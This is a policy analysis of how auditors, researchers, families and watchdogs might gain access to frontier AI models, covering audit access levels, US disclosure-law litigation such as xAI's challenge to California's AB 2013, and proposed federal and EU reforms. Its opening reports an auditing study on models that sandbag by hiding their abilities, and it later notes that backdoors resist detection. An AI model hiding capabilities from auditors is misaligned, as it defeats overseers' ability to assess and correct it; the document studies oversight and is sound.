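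An audit can fail even when the auditors have deep access. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, let auditors look inside five models that might have been hiding their abilities. The auditors classified only one model correctly, or two when they could also train the models.

### Proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. Each includes everything in the level before it.

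| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training; raw reasoning; filters switched off on request | The developer's hidden instructions, an outline of the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Word probabilities and further training on chosen data | Detailed description of the internal test methods | At least 20 | Significant jumps in capability |
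| 3 | All internal activity and the safety filters themselves | Full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 | Release decisions that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues believe the EU's code of practice requires at least first-level access, which is far more than a customer gets. In practice, outside evaluators have had too little time, with only a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tested a closed model with third-level access.

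Unlike Goyal and colleagues, they say that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, even with the full training data, an auditor would struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) through queries. But they accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline, so the two groups disagree less than they seem to. More queries can replace access to a model's internals when an auditor is measuring something that shows up regularly in the answers, but not when searching for something rare or deliberately hidden.

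Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance based on how much an auditor has to take the company's word for. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible. Testing a model cannot show whether its developer left out an unwelcome result. The auditors they propose would examine the organisation as well as the model, through governance records, figures on how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff.

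For developers worried about leaks, Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors work on site at nuclear facilities. They also describe a method in which the company gives the auditor a mock model for designing tests, then runs those tests on the real model. This method depends on the company running the tests honestly, so the company could still swap the answers.

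### What each claimant would need

The bereaved family mainly needs logs and the ability to query the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an investigator who has the logs, the system's hidden instructions and a record of the tools it used, but not the model's internals. That access would be enough to establish what the chatbot told a relative and under what instructions.

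An expert would have to rerun similar conversations on the same version of the model to show that its safeguards were unreliable. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 conversations, the expert needs about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so the family's lawyers should ask for a large number of queries. They would also need the company's documents, but probably not the model's weights.

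Testing a job applicant's suspicion of discrimination takes many queries. An equality body could measure a recruitment tool's fairness gap by submitting thousands of applications that differ only in details such as the applicant's name. The equality body should not let the company see these applications in advance, and it would need access to the model's internals mainly if it suspected the company of altering the tool's answers.

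To check OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, the Midas Project would mostly need documents showing the company's test results and its experts' reasoning. New tests could show that the model has this ability, but not whether OpenAI had good reason to think otherwise at release.

The access the academic needs depends on the claim. To show that a public chatbot gives dangerous help, they need only query it and find one clear example. To show that the developer's tests were too easy, they need the tests and preferably a "helpful-only" version of the model. To confirm that the model lacks a dangerous ability, they would have to train it further and examine its internals, and even then the answer might be uncertain. Cen and colleagues propose that judges look for the least access that would support a claim. That test could sort these requests, but the academic has no lawsuit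 in which a judge could apply it.

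## Can a law force developers to disclose, or does secrecy have legal protection?

A law can force developers to disclose information, and California's laws already do. But American companies can challenge these laws under the Constitution, and their case is much stronger against a duty to publish information than against a duty to show it to an official in confidence. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has brought the first such challenge, which a federal appeals court heard on 18 November 2026.

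### California's training-data law

AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the data behind it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. Developers can give the number of data points as a range, and they do not have to publish the data itself.

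This gives outsiders much less than they might want. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that an illustrator could learn where a company got its images and when, but not whether it used one of her drawings. The law has no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to enforce it through the state's unfair competition law.

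xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the duty took effect. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property taken for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be such property. xAI argues that because a trade secret is valuable only while rivals don't know it, if a state makes a company publish it, the company loses the secret's whole value and gets nothing in return. In 2002 another federal appeals court relied on this reasoning to block a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies reveal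 their ingredients.

AB 2013 is more vulnerable to legal challenge than most disclosure laws because it covers systems released since January 2022, more than two years before the state passed it. Companies made the earlier systems without knowing they would have to describe the training data.

Judge Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but said xAI had offered "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors', as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. xAI has since posted one that names only broad groups of data, while continuing to defend its trade-secret claim. It told the appeals court that even a partial account of its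 sources could show rivals what to collect. A detailed account could do that, but California accepts that the law requires only high-level descriptions.

The *Monsanto* ruling also helps states that give companies notice before requiring disclosure. Monsanto had a claim only for data it submitted while a law promised confidentiality, not for data it submitted after Congress had warned companies that the government might disclose it. SB 53 applies to future conduct and lets companies redact trade secrets, so a claim against it would be weaker. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls such provisions a "safety valve". Even a company that won might get money instead of secrecy, because the Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to pay for what it takes but does not forbid the taking.

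### Vague duties

A company should be able to tell what a law requires before the state punishes it for a violation. xAI objected that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point". The law's list of 12 topics is also not exhaustive, so a developer could cover all of them and still face a lawsuit for leaving something out.

Bernal found this unconvincing for now, because the list makes the phrase "high-level summary" reasonably clear and xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. xAI also asked whether it must describe systems it licenses from others, but it had not shown that it licensed any.

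The objection would be harder to make against SB 53's safety frameworks, because each developer writes its own. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the ambiguous wording was OpenAI's, not the state's. A developer could still argue that the statute is unclear about how detailed a risk summary must be.

### The right to stay silent

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak, and it covers companies and statements of fact. xAI set out this objection to forced disclosure most fully in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which supports drug companies in a separate Supreme Court case. xAI argued that judges would apply the strictest review if a state banned drug makers from explaining their prices, so they should be as strict when a state forces the companies to explain them.

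xAI also argued that California's reasoning has no stopping point. Customers might like to know what a car maker really thinks of a competitor's SUV, or what its staff said about a flaw in their own. If usefulness to customers is enough, a state could demand almost any internal document. This is the best argument in the case. When the appeals court heard it, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

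California replied that the summaries help people choose between products, which it called "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026) compared the summaries to ingredient labels, and noted that xAI's lawyers had likened training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, also sided with the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) called for relaxed review of laws that provide accurate information about products.

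The ingredient comparison works for AB 2013 because the summary describes what went into the product. It works less well for SB 53, which makes large developers publish their own assessment of whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

### Three levels of review

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that a judge might apply to a disclosure law, and the choice of standard often decides the case.

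**Strict scrutiny** is the usual standard when the government dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and few laws survive. SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. California could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it might still lose, because the developer would argue that a confidential report to the Office of Emergency Services would protect the public just as well without forcing the developer to speak publicly.

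Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, which traditionally means speech that proposes a sale. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without requiring more than necessary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in their assessments. California could argue that business customers and insurers use this information to decide whether to rely on a model. The state might need evidence of this, and the developer could argue that a shorter statement would be enough.

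**The *Zauderer* rule** is the easiest for a state to satisfy. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose the court costs. The rule requires that a compelled statement be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. SB 53's requirement to publish a new model's release date, languages and intended uses would pass easily.

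A developer's conclusion that a model is unlikely to help someone build a biological weapon might not count as "uncontroversial". The appeals court that covers California has struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. The comparison is imperfect because those warnings made companies convey the state's opinion, whereas a developer writes its own risk summary.

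Bernal treated the AB 2013 summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He thought the summaries might well be factual and uncontroversial, but he did not apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that no customer could use the summaries, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win later if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use or that the state had required too much disclosure.

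### The appeal and the Supreme Court

Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the appeals court judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case. The judges cited their court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI found no decision by 28 November. The case before Bernal is on hold, and companies must still publish their summaries. A ruling for California would leave the law in force but would not settle whether it is constitutional.

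The climate ruling is the more revealing one for SB 53. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reported that the court let California make companies report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on their indirect emissions and their financial risks from climate change. SB 53 requires some plain facts, comparable to the emissions figures the court allowed, but its risk summaries look more like the reports it blocked.

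The drug-price case could change the rules for disclosure laws generally. In 2025 a divided panel of the same appeals court upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report how they set prices, and Bernal relied on that decision. The companies' trade group then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, *PhRMA v. O'Day*. On 22 June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's opinion, which they do in only about a dozen cases a term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*). If they took the case and required strict scrutiny, their ruling could undermine AB 2013 even if xAI loses its own appeal.

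### Which duties are most exposed

A broad ruling for xAI could threaten the publication duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The headline is overstated because some duties would probably survive. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, so a state could still punish a company for lying about its safety tests.

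Duties to publish judgements about risk are the most open to legal challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask instead for facts tied to the product. The academic who doubts a developer's biological-weapons tests might lose little from this. A law could require the developer to disclose the number of testers, the questions they asked and how often the model helped them, and the academic could draw their own conclusions.

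A law requiring confidential access is much easier to defend in court than one requiring public disclosure. A trade secret is still a secret when a regulator, judge or approved researcher reads it under a duty of confidence, so the company keeps its property. Courts already order companies to hand over trade secrets in discovery, under protective orders. Letting an official query a model is also hard to describe as forcing the company to speak.

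A court may block a reporting law even if the reports would stay confidential. In 2024 the appeals court blocked a California law that required online companies to write confidential reports to the state on the risks their products posed to children. The judges objected to making companies form and record an opinion about harmful content. A duty to hand over existing test results, or to open the model, should therefore be easier to defend in court than a duty to write a new assessment. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*, the drug companies have also asked the Supreme Court about "a government reporting requirement", so a broad ruling could affect some reports to officials.

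Companies also have a Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A law on model access could meet this requirement by letting the developer challenge a demand before it faces a penalty.

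European companies do not have as strong a right to stay silent. EU law protects trade secrets and property, but the Court of Justice held in Dun & Bradstreet that a country cannot let secrecy prevail in every dispute.

### Secrecy for security

Developers also have a security reason for secrecy, which would apply even if they had no competitors. Someone who steals a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, and the company cannot get the weights back. If a model gave useful help with a pathogen during a test, the transcript could also help a terrorist. These dangers justify controlled access, in which vetted people examine the material on secure computers and leave without copies.

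The need to keep some test details secret does not by itself justify withholding the conclusions. The public can learn that a model crossed a danger threshold, or that its safeguards failed in 3% of tests, without learning how to repeat the failure.

The best argument against requiring developers to publish even their conclusions is that conclusions can be dangerous too. A company that reports that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks tells thieves which weights are worth stealing and hostile governments what is now possible. A published failure rate may encourage attackers to keep trying before the company has fixed the flaw. Statements that are harmless separately can reveal a method when combined. A developer that must publish every bad result also has a reason to run fewer tests.

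This is a good reason to delay releasing some conclusions, particularly while a flaw remains unfixed, but a poor reason to let the developer alone decide what to withhold, since companies announce dangerous abilities when it suits them, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check whether a developer's redactions were necessary.

### The federal push to override state laws

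Congress could override the state laws even if the courts uphold them, because federal law takes precedence over conflicting state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. xAI is making the same First Amendment argument in court.

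The order asked officials to draft legislation overriding state AI laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace state ones. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and an agency can override one only if Congress has given it that power. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws, and both SB 53 and AB 2013 remained in force.

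A bipartisan group in the House has proposed the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set rules on what developers reveal about their training data. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) warns that a federal duty to publish would probably face the same First Amendment challenge as California's. A federal law that only cancelled state duties would not face that challenge, because it would not compel speech. Congress could therefore find it legally easier to remove the state disclosure laws than to replace them.

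The effect of an override on outsiders would depend on its wording. If it covered only state rules on catastrophic risk, the watchdog group would lose the frameworks it checks developers against, but the bereaved family could still sue. If it covered any state law that affects how companies design AI models, a developer would argue that it also blocked the family's defective-design claim, and with it their chance of discovery.

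## Which reforms would give outsiders an enforceable right?

A developer can refuse requests from almost any outsider who has not sued over an injury. Legislators who want to change this can build on the AI bills now before the US Congress, or borrow from laws on social media, chemicals, cars and air pollution. These bills and laws differ in who can use them, what they give access to, what happens when a company refuses, how much they cost, and how easily they can be abused.

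### Licensed verifiers

The most developed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers. A developer would have to hire one if, over the previous three years, it had earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

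A wider group of developers, those with at least $1 billion of AI spending, would need a yearly audit by a licensed verifier, which would judge whether they follow their own safety frameworks and whether those frameworks are good enough. The bill's standard is unusual because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would have to forecast a model's benefits as well as its dangers, and an optimistic forecast could let a seriously dangerous model pass.

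Section 5(e) would give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. The developer could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The verifier's report would have to describe any material limits on its access. The section does not mention weights or "helpful-only" versions, so a verifier might have to argue that they are reasonably necessary.

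A developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so refusing for a year could cost up to $365 million. Only the US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in to the scheme, could bring the case.

The verifier would send its findings to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The department would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had verified were found to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had already identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give the verifier a reason to report problems. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the idea, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a statute. It also wants officials to be able to make companies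 fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

### What the FRONTIER Act leaves out

The academic, the bereaved family and the Midas Project could not choose the verifier, ask it to run a test or appeal its findings. They could read a summary and a redacted copy of its report, which the developer must publish within 30 days.

Under section 5(j), only federal officials or a participating state attorney general can ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction that seems excessive. A small amendment could let anyone ask and require the department to publish its reasons. This need not cost much, since the department could review each redaction once, however many people complained.

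Section 5(r) would exempt the verifiers' reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, including parts that contain no secrets. The exemption would not cover incident reports, which fall under a different section, but an agency could often withhold those as confidential business information.

Section 4(g) would let members of the public report a "critical safety incident". Its definition of an incident is better than California's because it includes losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt. Hugging Face could probably have reported OpenAI's agents under this rule. As in California, though, officials would have to review developers' reports but could ignore everyone else's, including Hugging Face's.

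The bill would give injured people one new kind of lawsuit, against the verifier. They would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury, and could not begin discovery until the court had resolved any motion to dismiss. The bill otherwise makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophic risks in models they have assessed.

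Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. The developer could demand a hearing, see the government's evidence and ask a federal court in Washington to set aside a final order. Outsiders would have no right to ask for an order. If the secretary declined to act, a court would probably apply the usual presumption that it cannot review a decision not to enforce the law.

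Section 9 could leave outsiders worse off. It would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The audit category expressly includes duties to give access to a model, its weights or its evaluation results. If California gave academics a right to test frontier models for biological dangers, a developer could argue that federal law overrides it. The family's claims would be safer, because section 9 preserves generally applicable laws and state rules that protect minors from AI.

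This may change. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". A right of access would be hard to classify, because it gives people information without directly requiring a safer model.

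The bill's chances are uncertain. As of September, it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress does not pass it by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

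### Anthropic's bill and a stricter design

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours, but only a federal judge could then suspend the model.

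Anthropic's draft bill does not require evaluators to hold a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, warned that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He also thought the draft had better rules than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators' access to information. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reported that the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

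Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company would revise the wording on state laws and wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. In the reply, which thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he also said that Anthropic was still looking for ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators.

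Brundage and colleagues address that problem more fully. They propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It is modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

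They would also have auditors examine addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm. Such an audit could show how a chatbot handles people in distress, whereas the FRONTIER Act, like California's law, covers only catastrophic risks. But the full report would go to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. All three designs would give officials better evidence, but none would give outsiders a right to demand it.

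### Vetted researchers

The EU already gives academics a right of this kind against social media companies. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must give vetted researchers non-public data for research on systemic risks, which include threats to public security, minors and mental well-being. The Commission designates a service as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

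An academic who wants to know whether a platform's AI assistant encourages self-harm would apply for data either directly to the national regulator where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland, or through the regulator in their own country. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that the data is necessary, and be able to keep it secure. They must also promise to publish the results free of charge.

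The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. It must suggest another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides whether to change the request. A trade secret may therefore change how the academic sees the data, for instance by requiring a secure room, without ending the project.

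A platform that still refuses risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Platforms have no power to approve the resulting paper, whereas Anthropic had that power over SecureBio's review.

The system is slow. Researchers could not apply until 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. The 80 working days amount to about four months, and an AI company might replace a model in that time.

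The clearest enforcement so far concerns a related rule in Article 40, which requires platforms to let qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, use data that is already public. On 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening the case, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access and partly over its paid blue ticks and advertising archive. X challenged the fine in court. In October 2025 the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access to public data too difficult.

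Researchers can sometimes enforce the public-data rule themselves. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access to public data before Germany's federal election. X contested the order.

The Digital Services Act covers services, not AI models, so a chatbot falls under Article 40 only if it is part of a designated service or the Commission designates it separately. Grok is partly covered because it operates within X, and the Commission opened an investigation into its use there in January 2026. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. In early 2026 the Commission was considering whether to designate it.

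Designation would let researchers request records such as moderation decisions or the results of tests on new features. This access would suit research on self-harm much better than research on biological weapons. A researcher who doubts a developer's biological tests would have to argue that the tests are evidence about a risk to public security, and Article 40 would still provide only data, not a version of the model without its safety training.

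Legislators could add a similar right to the AI Act. The AI Office would vet applicants, and developers would have to give approved applicants records and a way to query the model. The main cost would be staff, because the office has few safety specialists and each application needs one. The main risk of abuse is a leak of the material, which vetting and secure rooms can reduce but not eliminate. The right would also exclude the family, and perhaps the Midas Project unless legislators extended it to nonprofit watchdogs, as Article 40 does for public data.

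### Petitions that officials must answer

Section 4 of the US Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency make companies test a chemical if it may present an unreasonable risk and there is too little information to judge its effects. Section 21 lets anyone petition the agency to use this power.

The agency has 90 days to grant or deny the petition, and must publish its reasons for a denial. If it denies the petition or misses the deadline, the petitioner has 60 days to sue. The judge considers the evidence afresh instead of deferring to the agency. Congress has therefore reversed the usual rule that courts don't review agency inaction for these petitions.

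A section 4 petitioner has to show only that a chemical may be dangerous and that the existing evidence cannot settle whether it is. An AI version of this standard would suit the academic, who could argue that a developer's biological tests were too easy to show whether its model helps people make weapons.

A right to petition for testing can fail to produce the tests requested. In 2020 six North Carolina groups asked the US Environmental Protection Agency to make the chemical company Chemours test 54 PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals, which the groups linked to its factory near Fayetteville. The agency refused in January 2021, reconsidered, and announced that December that it had granted the petition. But it planned to rely on its own national testing programme, which would test a smaller set of representative chemicals. The groups sued, arguing that this amounted to a denial. A federal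 judge dismissed the case in 2023, and an appeals court agreed in 2024, because the law lets petitioners challenge a denial and the agency had formally granted the petition.

The fluoride case went much better for the petitioners but took far longer. In 2016 campaigners asked the agency to ban adding fluoride to drinking water. It refused, and they sued in 2017. After two trials, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled in September 2024 that fluoride at the level American water systems use poses an unreasonable risk of lowering children's IQ. He ordered the agency to begin regulatory action but let it choose which action to take. The agency appealed in January 2025.

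The campaigners had asked for regulation rather than testing, so they had to prove the risk itself. They also needed standing, which came from a woman's own exposure to fluoridated water. Someone petitioning about AI would also need standing in federal court. The academic might not have it, but a law that entitled petitioners to a published answer would give someone whose petition officials had ignored a better argument for standing.

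Petitions about car defects are much weaker. Anyone can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate a defect, and the agency must answer within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses. In the 1980s the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked the agency to reopen an investigation into Ford cars that could slip from park into reverse. The agency refused, and in 1988 the federal appeals court in Washington held that judges could not review the refusal.

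Even the weaker procedure can produce useful information. In 2019 a petitioner asked the agency to investigate reports that Tesla cars accelerated unexpectedly. The agency answered in January 2021, many months after its deadline, but it had examined crash data the petitioner could not have obtained, and it explained that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Someone who doubted OpenAI's claims about long-range autonomy would learn more from an answer like that than the Midas Project learned from California's attorney general.

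People could flood officials with petitions, or a company could request expensive tests to delay a competitor's product. A law could require petitioners to submit evidence and disclose who paid for the petition, and let officials answer similar petitions together.

### Citizen suits

Some American environmental laws let private people sue to enforce them. Under the Clean Air Act, anyone can sue a company that is violating an emission limit or has repeatedly violated one. The plaintiff must first give 60 days' notice to the company, the state and the federal agency. If the government is already diligently pursuing the company in court, the plaintiff can join that case but cannot start another.

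Any penalties go to the US Treasury. The Supreme Court held in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a water-pollution case, that people living near a polluter can still have standing to seek them, because penalties deter further pollution. Plaintiffs who win can recover their legal costs.

In 2010, Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil over pollution from its complex in Baytown, Texas. They relied heavily on reports of excess emissions that the law required the company to file. A judge imposed a $14.25 million penalty, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Exxon's appeal in June 2025, nearly 15 years after the lawsuit began.

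A lawsuit like this depends on clear limits and public records of whether the company has met them. The Midas Project's September complaint about missing risk ratings would qualify, but its February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would not, because the court would first have to settle the dispute over the model's autonomy. In federal court the group would also need an injured member, which is harder to show for a chatbot than for a refinery with people living nearby.

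Congress could get around that problem by offering private plaintiffs part of the penalty. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that whistleblowers who sue over fraud against the government have standing because the law gives them a share of the government's claim. But a reward would also encourage the lawsuits that critics fear most.

### Senator Blackburn's bill

Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (U.S. Senate, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate*, 2026) would create two quite different rights to sue.

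Section 731 would let individuals sue an AI developer, alone or in a class action, for harm caused by a careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise about the product or a dangerous defect. Harm includes physical injury, financial loss, damage to reputation and mental anguish. A court could award damages and legal costs, and order the company to change its conduct. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive these rights.

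The family would benefit most, because it cannot see the developer's records. In some cases a court could infer that a product was defective without proof of the specific defect, if defects ordinarily cause that kind of harm. But the section gives no separate right to inspect the model, so access would still depend on discovery.

Section 206 would create something closer to a citizen suit. Companies would have to tell the government every quarter how many jobs they had cut or created because of AI. The labour secretary "or any other person" with reason to believe a company had broken this rule could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million, payable to the Treasury, and an order to comply. Settlements would need a judge's approval and would have to require compliance. A federal court might dismiss a suit by a plaintiff who had not been injured, but the bill also allows suits in state courts.

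Congress could use the wording of section 206 for a duty to publish a safety framework or answer a petition, because nothing in the section is specific to employment.

### The case against private lawsuits

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a Progressive Policy Institute paper, Goldberg and Hansen (2025) argue that private lawyers should seek compensation for injured people and leave law enforcement to officials. They say a prosecutor can decide that an honest mistake needs correction rather than a fine, but a lawyer who earns money from penalties has a strong incentive to sue.

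Goldberg and Hansen's main example is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which lets people claim up to $1,500 for each unwanted call or text, with no overall limit. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than in 2023. In one case, a jury's verdict led to $925 million in damages, and an appeals court sent the award back for the judge to consider whether it was unconstitutionally large. Defendants often settle weak claims because losing would be ruinous. Goldberg and Hansen add that the problem is worse in state courts, which can hear claims from uninjured people.

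Goldberg and Hansen are right about the incentive to sue for a large settlement, but it comes mainly from multiplying a fixed payment by thousands of people. A lawyer seeking such a settlement would gain little from a law that let a plaintiff obtain only an order to publish a missing document, plus reasonable costs. Goldberg and Hansen also say that Congress largely fixed abusive securities lawsuits in 1995, when it required plaintiffs to identify the misleading statement and show a loss. That suggests legislators can design a private right in a way that discourages abuse.

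Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, and the results offer evidence both for and against such a right. In 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union used the law to obtain a settlement that barred Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, from selling its database to most private businesses in the United States. But the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning its workers' fingerprints, because the state's supreme court counted every scan as a separate violation. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one payment.

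Goldberg and Hansen also argue that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and deceptive trade already cover harm from AI. That argument is reasonable for an injured person who wants compensation, but not for an academic or watchdog group that wants to know whether a developer kept its safety promises. Without a private right to sue, outsiders cannot find out whether officials had good reasons for not pursuing a complaint.

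### Penalties for refusing to disclose

Legislators could also help people who have already sued. The EU's new product liability rules, for example, will make courts presume a defect if a company withholds evidence.

Blackburn's bill includes a similar idea from the TRAIN Act, which senators had already introduced separately. Under the 2025 version, a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained a model on their work could get a subpoena for the training records from a court clerk without suing first. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. A judge could punish someone who asked for a subpoena in bad faith.

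This would solve the catch-22 Cen and colleagues describe. Congress could do the same for other people with a plausible claim. A job applicant could demand a recruitment tool's bias tests, and the family could demand a chatbot's test results on suicide.

A presumption does not guarantee disclosure. Suppose the family claims $10 million from a company with damning test results. If the company discloses them, the family has a 90% chance of winning, so the company expects to pay $9 million. If it refuses, the presumption gives the family a 60% chance, and the expected cost falls to $6 million. A company with good results might face only a 20% chance of losing if it disclosed them, so it would hand them over. These numbers are invented, but they show that a weak presumption gets records mainly from companies whose records help their case.

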